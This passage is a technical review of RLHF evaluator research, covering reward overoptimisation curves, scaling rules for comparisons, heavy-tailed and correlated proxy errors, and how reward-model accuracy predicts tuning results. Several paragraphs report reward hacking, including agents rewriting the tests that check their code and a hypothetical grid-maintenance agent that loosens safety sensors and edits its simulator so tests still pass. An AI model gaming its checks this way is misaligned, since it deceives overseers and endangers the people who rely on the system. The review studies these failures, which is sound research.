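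The sign estimator can't solve the example that Aouad and colleagues use to criticise standard RLHF. In a version of that example, 70 per cent of people gain 1 from an option and 30 per cent lose 4, so its average utility is −0.5. With κ = 1, people still choose it 52 per cent of the time. Standard reward learning gives it a positive reward, and so would the sign estimator, which follows the majority. The population isn't symmetric, so the estimator's guarantee doesn't apply. A minority has the most to lose in lopsided populations like this one, and one comparison per person doesn't reveal whether a population is lopsided.

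### Different policies for different groups

If the system knows something about its users, it doesn't have to give everyone the same mixture of responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose a method that learns a single policy that takes account of each user's groups. The groups may overlap, so a user can be both a parent and a coffee expert. The method still needs only one comparison per user. With enough data, it achieves Gölz and colleagues' optimal distortion for every group at once, measured against the best single mixture of responses for that group.

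The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members want similar things. If giving each member their own favourite response would raise the group's average utility by 0.05 over the best single mixture, then at κ = 5 the method loses at most about 0.08 with unlimited data. If all members share a favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to always give it, the loss is zero. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the guarantee is no stronger than the original bound.

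Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person, which the higher-rated coffee always won, and used other people's ratings to measure the result. They recorded the distortion for the worst-off of six groups.

| Method | Coffee ratings | AI-generated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
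| Untuned reference policy | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The second column comes from a similar test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing different personas. On the coffee ratings, Nash learning raised the average for the whole population but left the worst-off group with a higher distortion than no tuning. The theory gives no guarantee in either test, because κ is infinite when choices always follow the ratings. The groupwise method kept most of its advantage when the researchers added Bradley–Terry noise with κ = 4.

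Brodkey and colleagues describe both studies as exploratory, and they chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings. The tests also offered only four coffees or six answers, so they did not require predicting preferences for responses that nobody has compared. In practice, developers would need to know which groups matter before training. They would also need about ten times as many comparisons overall to reach the same precision for a group that makes up 1 per cent of users as for one that makes up 10 per cent.

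## What happens when a model is optimised hard against the evaluator

Even an evaluator that orders responses perfectly can lead to a poor policy, and real evaluators also make errors. As the example of 1,000 responses showed, a modest search for high scores can improve a policy, but a harder search finds the responses that the evaluator overrates.

### How selection picks up errors

Suppose a response's score is its true reward plus an independent error. A high score may then mean that the response is good, that the evaluator overrated it, or both. Gao and colleagues show that when rewards and errors are both normally distributed, a response that scores s points above average has a true reward above average by

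s · Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(error)]

If true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, then on average 80% of a response's lead in score reflects true reward. For a response that scores 2 points above the mean, 1.6 points are true reward and 0.4 are error. If errors vary as much as true rewards do, half of the lead is error.

In this simple model, the true reward rises more slowly than the score as selection gets harder, but it always rises. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so something else must have contributed. They think the main cause is that the policy moves beyond the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. In the training data, for example, longer answers may always be better, so the reward model learns to favour length. Tuning first makes answers longer where this helps, then keeps lengthening them after it has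 stopped helping.

Gao and colleagues did not expect the models of 2022 to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and they warned that their results might not hold once models could. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* now includes a category for agents that change how they are measured, for instance by rewriting the tests that check their code.

### The curves for best-of-N and reinforcement learning

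Gao and colleagues measured how the gold reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. They plotted the gain against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two formulas fitted well:

best-of-N: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a describes the early benefit of tuning, and b describes how quickly the evaluator's errors erode it. The KL divergence of best-of-N is usually calculated as log N − (N − 1)/N, so the first formula gives the gain for any N. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, it gives:

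| N | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.81 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

The gain peaks at 4 nats and falls to zero at 16 nats. Drawing 10,000 samples gives a slightly worse result than drawing ten. In general, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). An evaluator with half the b would therefore double the maximum gain and move the peak to 16 nats.

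Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to about 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested them up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

The constants differ between the two methods, so a KL divergence that is safe for one may not be safe for the other. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise. Best-of-N searches close to the initial policy, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the previous one. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of KL divergence, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

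To see what moves the curve, Gao and colleagues varied one part of the set-up at a time:

- Reward models with more parameters gave higher gold rewards, and b fell smoothly as their size increased. In reinforcement learning, a hardly depended on the reward model's size.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. Training for four passes over the same comparisons changed nothing, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially.
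- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from tuning than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a better position. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.
- A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier. At a given KL divergence it raised the proxy reward but produced no measurable improvement in the gold reward.

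These results support the argument that the evaluator sets the limit, since the peak's position changed with the reward model but barely changed with the policy. However, the researchers tested only two policy sizes, and they suspected that their KL penalty result depended on their training settings.

The curve for reinforcement learning also suggests that collecting fresh labels during tuning would help. If developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the gain becomes d(a − b·log d + b·log k). With b = 0.25 and d = 10, four rounds would add about 3.5 points. Gao and colleagues derived this formula by assuming that a and b stay constant and that distances add up across rounds, and they left testing it to later work.

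### The same shape in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it doesn't use a reward model to score the policy's new responses. They tuned Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of λ each. They then had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and used the win rate in place of the gold reward.

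For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When λ was small, most models did best after seeing a quarter of the training data, then got worse. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO was the least affected, and the largest model tuned with it showed little or no decline.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore confirms the hump but doesn't show which formula describes it. The hump remained after correcting for length, so the models were exploiting more than GPT-4's or the annotators' preference for long answers.

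Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss function, which leaves much of the policy undetermined, as in the example of the 9-point response. Part of the failure therefore comes from the algorithm, since a separate reward model would at least have scored responses outside the preference pairs, though perhaps wrongly.

### How much more comparisons can help

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how a and b depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a rule for the best gain that a given amount of data can support. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain grows roughly as

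√min(log M, K)

Their model has a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. An annotator compares M pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of their rewards or the future prompt. The reference policy picks a suitable response without knowledge of the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The tuned policy can use the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the reference policy may not exceed K.

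The upper bound has two halves. One half uses only the KL budget. When the reference policy chooses the response, the average of exp(t(R − μ)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for any t > 0, where R is the reward of the chosen response. This follows from the normal distribution. A standard inequality then links averages under the two policies, for any quantity f:

E_tuned[f] ≤ K + log E_ref[exp(f)]

Setting f = t(R − μ) and dividing by t gives

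gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, so the gain is at most σ√(2K). This bound holds for any evaluator, because the argument doesn't depend on how the tuned policy gets its information.

The other half uses only the number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those earns μ on average. At best, then, the policy finds the highest reward among the compared responses that suit the prompt, or falls back on an average response. Let Z be how far this best choice lies above μ, or zero if it lies below. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are suitable. The exponential of a maximum can't exceed the sum of the exponentials, so

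E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2)

By Jensen's inequality, exp(t·E[Z]) is no larger than E[exp(tZ)]. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. The same choice of the best t gives a gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), and both halves together give

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

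Because of the logarithm, extra data helps very little. With p = 1, the part of the bound that depends on data is 3.77σ for 600 comparisons and 5.16σ for 300,000, an increase of about 37 per cent for 500 times as many labels. Doubling 3.77σ would take about a trillion comparisons. The bound is the same for perfect labels and for noisy ones that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The bound also suggests how far to tune. When p = 1, its two halves are equal at a KL budget of 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000, and a larger budget can't raise the bound. Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget proportional to log(pM), but developers can't measure p directly.

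A policy can be constructed that comes close to the upper bound. The construction uses all M comparisons to cover every possible pair from about √(2M) responses, or about 775 responses when M is 300,000. For large M, the policy's gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound.

The construction also helps explain why true reward falls in practice. Its proxy scores each response by the average true reward that the labels imply. Any policy's expected true reward then equals its expected proxy reward, so a larger KL budget never makes the result worse. Limited data can therefore explain why the gain stops growing, but true reward falls only if the evaluator uses the data poorly, for example when a reward model assigns a high score based on very little evidence.

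### Testing the rule

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, and the gold model judged 300 pairs for each prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts.

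For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses and used the proxy either to pick the best of N or to reweight the responses as KL-regularised tuning would. They recorded the highest average gold reward achieved with each proxy at any strength of optimisation. The table gives R², the share of the variation in these peaks that each formula explains, for four of the ten settings.

| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
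|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, noiseless, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The returns to extra comparisons diminish much faster than they would under a square-root relationship. The R² of 0.97 to 0.99 reported in the abstract applies only to noiseless labels. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, R² was between 0.947 and 0.963.

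The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. For the smallest proxy, the difference was never statistically significant, and log M fitted the noisy labels slightly better. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted better when the labels were noiseless. The two formulas are hard to separate over this range because, if they agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4 per cent of the total rise. But going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add a further 74 per cent of that rise under log M and 59 per cent under √log M.

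The study used no human labels. It also trained no policy, because both methods only select from or reweight existing responses. It located each peak using gold rewards, which a developer wouldn't have when deciding where to stop. More comparisons always meant more prompts, so the results don't separate the benefit of extra labels from that of more varied prompts.

The model also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed, which wasn't quite true for the four prompts the researchers checked, although the rule fitted anyway. The assumption of independence matters more. Under it, a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair, whereas a real reward model generalises. If the true reward depended only on warmth, for example, a reward model could learn from a few hundred comparisons that warmer replies are better, and then rank any number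 of new ones. The gain would then depend almost entirely on K. The good fit suggests that real reward models generalise less than this, but it doesn't show that the bound holds for every kind of evaluator.

The bound is also proportional to σ, the spread of true rewards among the candidates, so doubling that spread would double the bound. Doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 would raise it by less than 3 per cent. In this model, developers who already have many labels would gain more from more varied candidates than from more labels.

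### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether a KL limit protects the policy from the evaluator's errors depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than under any exponential distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if a reward model's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that reference policy.

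The proof works by moving a little probability onto responses with very high scores. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. If a policy gives responses with errors above 1,000 a total probability of 1 per cent, its average score rises by at least 10 points. These responses originally had a total probability of one in a billion, so the KL divergence is about 0.01 · log(0.01/10⁻⁹), or slightly less when the other responses are included. The table compares this case with errors whose chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), which are not heavy-tailed.

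| Errors above | New probability | KL with heavy tail | KL with exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get its 10 points with almost no KL divergence by relying on ever rarer and larger errors, whereas with the exponential tail the divergence stays near 10 nats. The true reward hardly changes in the heavy-tailed case, because nearly all the policy's responses stay the same. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

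The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. An evaluator with a maximum score avoids the problem, but the maximum can distort the objective when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no reason to account for huge gains or losses if developers clipped its reward.

Light-tailed errors are safer. If they are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an unusually high score, but giving the best text they found a probability of 1 per cent would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average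 score by less than 0.03. The tests measured scores, not errors, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

If those models are typical, heavy tails don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on the true reward. Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator judges very good and very bad responses perfectly. Its errors on responses within 1 point of the average have a standard deviation of 2. These errors average zero and have light tails. Yet a response that scores 6 or more is over a million times as likely to be a mediocre one with a large error as an excellent one. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the responses above it approaches only 1. (The paper gives a limit of 0, but its assumptions imply 1.)

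### Correlated proxies

Evaluators usually look trustworthy because their scores rise and fall with quality on ordinary responses. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this into its definition of a proxy, whose scores must correlate positively with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. The paper defines reward hacking as optimisation of such a proxy that leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy. By this definition, the best-of-N policy in the earlier table is reward hacking only beyond 16 nats, although it is overoptimised from 4.

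One of their examples is a simulated road on which a few automated cars help to regulate traffic. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so it is a reasonable proxy. When the researchers optimised average speed, this correlation no longer held, and journeys became longer than under the original policy.

Unlike the 2ε bound, this definition allows a proxy to be wrong by any amount on rare behaviour. Suppose half of a policy's responses are plain, with a proxy score and true reward of 0, and nearly all the rest are good, with 1 for both. One response in 1,000 is broken text that scores 10 but has a true reward of −5. The correlation between score and true reward is still 0.64. A KL penalty may give too little protection against such errors. The chi-squared penalty in the table, which Huang and colleagues use, grows quickly when the policy favours rare responses.

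| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Broken replies | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| KL penalty, λ = 2 | 0.40 | 10% | 0.06 |
| Chi-squared penalty, λ = 1 | 0.15 | 1% | 0.69 |
| Chi-squared penalty, λ = 0.51 | 0.72 | 2% | 0.88 |

The policy with the chi-squared penalty moves further from the reference policy in KL divergence than the one with the KL penalty, yet its replies are far better. The KL penalty's exponential multiplier lets a score of 10 outweigh almost everything else. With a chi-squared penalty, the multiplier is only 1 + (score − average score)/λ. The average true reward then changes by the covariance of score and true reward divided by λ, so it rises whenever the two are positively correlated. This formula holds until λ falls just below 0.51 here, where some multipliers would become negative. A much weaker penalty would again lead to the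 broken text.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a chi-squared penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, and that the penalty can be weaker when the proxy reward correlates more strongly with the true reward. They penalise changes in the situations the policy reaches as well as in the actions it chooses, since a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. In four settings, including RLHF, this gave better true rewards than penalising changes in actions alone. Chi-squared penalties also tended to be less sensitive than KL penalties to the choice of λ, the penalty's weight. Developers still have to choose λ, and the safe value depends on the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which nobody observes.

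### When an agent can reach almost any outcome

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that is extremely good at bringing about whatever outcome the proxy scores highest. One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on regular simulation tests. Most outages occur because safety sensors shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the sensors' thresholds and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would do little damage because it could hardly get a code change accepted.

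They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The higher baseline is the value of the best policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward, roughly what the grid's owner has if the agent does nothing useful. The lower one is the value of skilfully optimising a reward that has nothing to do with what people want. To stay above the threshold v, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

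(1/p_att) · D(v ‖ u)

Here p_att is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome it aims for. The number u is the lower baseline plus an allowance for its variability, and D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. If v is 0.5 and u is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p_att is one in a million, the proxy then needs about 4 million bits. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so this takes at least 4 million comparisons.

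The factor 1/p_att arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Identifying one safe outcome helps little if the agent probably can't reach it, so the proxy has to correctly identify roughly 1/p_att safe outcomes.

The theorem assumes that outcomes have independent rewards, so the proxy can't generalise from one to another. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups that share a reward, where p_att refers to a whole group. They argue that the number of bits would remain prohibitive, but their argument relies on similar outcomes being either all reachable or all unreachable. If a capable agent could bring about some outcome in a large group such as "the grid runs safely" half the time, the minimum in the example would fall to 8 bits. How alarming the theorem is for a real agent therefore depends on how well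 its evaluator generalises, which the paper doesn't measure.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the higher baseline in this setting if the KL limit is strict enough. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and limit exist, but not how to find them. The proxy score can't be used to find the limit, because it keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall.

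## Why evaluator accuracy predicts tuning results poorly

Because the proxy score can keep rising while the true reward falls, developers need another way to judge an evaluator. Tuning a model with each candidate evaluator and comparing the results is expensive, so most developers instead measure each evaluator's accuracy on held-out pairs. Accuracy can mislead in principle, as shown by the evaluator that ordered 99.8 per cent of pairs correctly and still led to the worst response. Several research groups have tested how well accuracy predicts tuning results in practice.

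### Benchmark scores and tuned models

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, measures accuracy on pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared reward models' scores on RewardBench and on their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, with the quality of the models tuned with them. They used each of nine reward models to tune a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the response that each reward model scored highest became the chosen response in a DPO pair. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the tuned models.

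The best predictor of a tuned model's Arena score was its reward model's accuracy on pairs that Arena users had judged earlier, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores had a negative correlation, so reward models that did better on that benchmark tended to produce models with lower Arena scores.

With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also identified the best metric by comparing many, which tends to make it look better than it is. The scores in their online summary, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, show how far individual results can fall from the trend.

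| Reward model | Accuracy on hard prompts | Arena score after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| None (untuned model) | – | 1178 |

The Skywork model was three points more accurate than OffsetBias, but the policy tuned with Skywork scored 24 points lower, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Four of the nine reward models left the policy slightly below its untuned score, although those differences are within the margin of error. Across all nine, the correlation between accuracy and tuning results on hard prompts is 0.71. It drops to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which had the highest accuracy and the best results.

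An evaluator that ranks models well can also be a poor choice for tuning them. Another Skywork reward model, with 27 billion parameters, ranked 20 chat models on hard prompts almost exactly as users did. But it had the lowest accuracy of the nine on individual pairs, and the policy tuned with it scored 1173. Errors on single responses can cancel out over thousands of comparisons between two models, but DPO trains on the individual judgments.

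*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) added a harder test, which an evaluator passes only if it scores the best response in a list above all the others. GPT-4o judged 82 per cent of helpfulness pairs correctly but only 64 per cent of the lists. The researchers also had reward models pick the best of five responses and measured the quality of the picks on outside benchmarks. List scores generally predicted this quality better than pair scores did, and RewardBench scores predicted it poorly. Zhou and colleagues didn't tune a policy with reinforcement learning, which they considered slow and unstable.

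They also found that averages hide trade-offs. Among the top ten evaluators, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge of helpfulness but passed only 52 per cent of the harmlessness lists.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models in both selection and reinforcement learning. Most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts have one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent. For selection, 113 reward models picked the best of 16 responses from the open model Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven other benchmarks. For reinforcement learning, the researchers tuned the same model by PPO with 17 reward models. The reward models that scored lowest on the benchmark gave worse results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well when they suited the model being tuned.

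Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues found a similarly weak link between PPO results and scores on other benchmarks. They report the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs. This may make the reward models look more alike than they are, because a weak one can produce a good checkpoint before overoptimisation begins.

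In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested what a reward model represents internally instead of using response pairs. They froze the reward model and trained a small classifier on its internal state to predict labels for six qualities, such as harmlessness and correctness. For each quality, the classifier's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the win rate of a model tuned by PPO.

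This was an easier test than the one in *RewardBench 2*. The ten reward models were built from two Llama models and otherwise differed only in the amount of training data, which ranged from 50,000 to 400,000 examples. More data probably improves a reward model in most respects, so many other measures might have predicted the results equally well.

| Test | Evaluators | Method | Link with results |
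|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Reward models from a set of 19 evaluators | Best-of-5 | Positive |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Weak except among low scorers |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 closely related | PPO | Above 0.8 |

Accuracy predicts best-of-N results well because this method uses only the order of the scores. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar link for mathematics and code. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, DPO also used only the order, since the reward model was used to choose the pairs. PPO uses the scores themselves, so the gaps between them matter too.

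### Why small gaps slow down training

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain how these gaps affect policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. The explanation is easiest to follow for a policy that has a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each response. A higher logit makes the response more probable. Without a KL penalty, one update changes the logit of response y by

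step size · π(y) · [r̂(y) − average r̂]

The average score is over the policy's own responses. If the evaluator gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, every score is close to the average and the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of the scores with the reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the average score. Responses that the policy almost never writes contribute very little to this variance.

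Suppose two evaluators score three replies to the nervous speaker:

| Reply | Starting probability | True reward | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| List of tips | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Warm | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |

Evaluator A orders all three pairs correctly. Evaluator B puts the blunt reply above the tips, so its accuracy is 67 per cent. But the reward variance is 0.13 for B and 0.00006 for A. With a step size of 1, the first update raises the warm reply's logit by 0.14 under B and by 0.0026 under A. After ten updates, the average true reward rises from 0.35 to 0.84 under B but only to 0.36 under A. Tuning with A takes about 550 updates to reach 0.84.

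Evaluator B does well here because its mistake doesn't involve the best reply. If it had given the blunt reply the highest score by a wide margin, the policy would have learned to be blunt just as quickly.

With a KL penalty weighted by λ = 0.1, the ideal policy gives the warm reply 23 per cent of the time under evaluator A and more than 99 per cent under evaluator B. Evaluator A would therefore lead to a worse policy even with unlimited training, unless the developer lowered λ to match its smaller gaps.

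Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance at the start of tuning, averaged over the training prompts. Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. Low variance makes the initial updates small, and the proof shows that they can't grow quickly afterwards. The proof applies to ordinary language models, though it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

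Another of their theorems, for the simplified policy with separate logits, shows that high accuracy doesn't guarantee fast training. Suppose an evaluator scores the best of 1,000 responses far above the rest but ranks the other 999 in reverse order. It orders only 0.2 per cent of pairs correctly, but it can train the policy towards the best response quickly. A perfectly accurate evaluator can take arbitrarily long if the gaps between its scores are small enough.

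### Testing the effect of variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, as the policy and the existing reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy's own responses varied across the five models, from none to all. For the remaining prompts, the pairs came from other models' responses. A sixth evaluator ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did, but with much smaller gaps between scores. The team put all the scores on a common scale, then tuned the policy for six passes over the prompts with RLOO, a policy-gradient method.

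| Evaluator | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half and half | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold order with smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The evaluator that ranked responses in the same order as the gold reward, but with small gaps between their scores, raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate evaluators did. For the first couple of passes, tuning with one of the trained reward models raised the gold reward more than tuning with the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models and could then decline.

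After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The negative correlations don't show that accuracy is harmful, because they cover only six evaluators, one of which the researchers deliberately made both perfectly accurate and slow. Among the other five, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses have a correlation of 0.999, so it's impossible to tell from these five which one helps. The main evidence that variance has a separate effect comes from the artificial evaluator and the slow start under the gold reward.

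The table also shows a problem with benchmarks that use other models' responses. On such a benchmark, the evaluator trained only on the policy's responses would rank last, even though it was the most accurate of the five on the responses it had to score in training.

### Why the best evaluator depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on the policy's replies, so the same evaluator can suit one policy and not another. Suppose an evaluator scores warm replies 1 and all others 0. The reward variance is 0.16 for a policy that gives warm replies 20 per cent of the time, but about 0.001 for one that gives them 0.1 per cent of the time. A different evaluator would train the second policy faster if it rewarded good replies that the policy gives more often.

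Razin and colleagues looked for this effect with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and several Pythia and Llama policies. The reward model that produced the largest gain in gold reward varied by policy, and it was not always the most accurate one. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in gold reward.

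This might help explain why Malik and colleagues got poor PPO results when the reward model and policy came from different starting models. The reward model may have given the policy's responses scores that were too close together, or it may have scored them wrongly because they were unfamiliar. The PPO experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether standardising scores removes the effect

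GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which should help an evaluator with small gaps between its scores. In the example with the three replies, evaluator A is more accurate than B but has smaller gaps. Without the division, the first update raises the true reward about 23 times as fast under B as under A. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation under the policy removes A's disadvantage, and the first update then raises the true reward twice as fast under A as under B.

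But the division can't help when a group contains no good responses or when all its responses get the same score. It also enlarges an evaluator's random errors along with the gaps between scores. If evaluator A's scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, it would rank the tips above the warm reply 24 per cent of the time. Errors of the same size would almost never change evaluator B's ranking.

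GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, but Razin and colleagues' theorem covers updates without this division. In their main experiments, they rescaled each reward model as a whole, which preserves differences in how well it separates responses to particular prompts. They report that the implications of their theory also hold with GRPO, so the size of the gaps between rewards is probably only part of the explanation.

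### When the same evaluator trains and grades

Researchers also have to measure the tuned models to find out which evaluator works best. If they use the training evaluator for this, they count its errors as successes. Suppose tuning raises a policy's score on the training evaluator by 2 points, of which 0.5 comes from better responses and 1.5 from responses that the evaluator overrates. A second evaluator would show a gain of about 0.5 if its errors were unrelated to the first's, but it could show much more if both overrated long answers, for example.

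Oh and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two ways of choosing pairs for DPO. One picked pairs at random, and the other picked prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. In each setting, the same judge labelled the pairs and later measured the tuned policy's win rate against its starting version.

| Policy and task | Judge | Win rate with random pairs | Win rate with selected pairs |
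|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, following instructions | DeBERTa | 81% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, following instructions | Skywork | 46% | 53% |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness | Beaver | 55% | 76% |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 69% | 65% |

For both policies, the better method depends on the judge. The results are averages over three runs, and some varied so widely that the differences may be due to chance. Oh and colleagues conclude that selecting pairs offers little consistent advantage over choosing them at random, especially since each cycle took about 20 times as long with selection.

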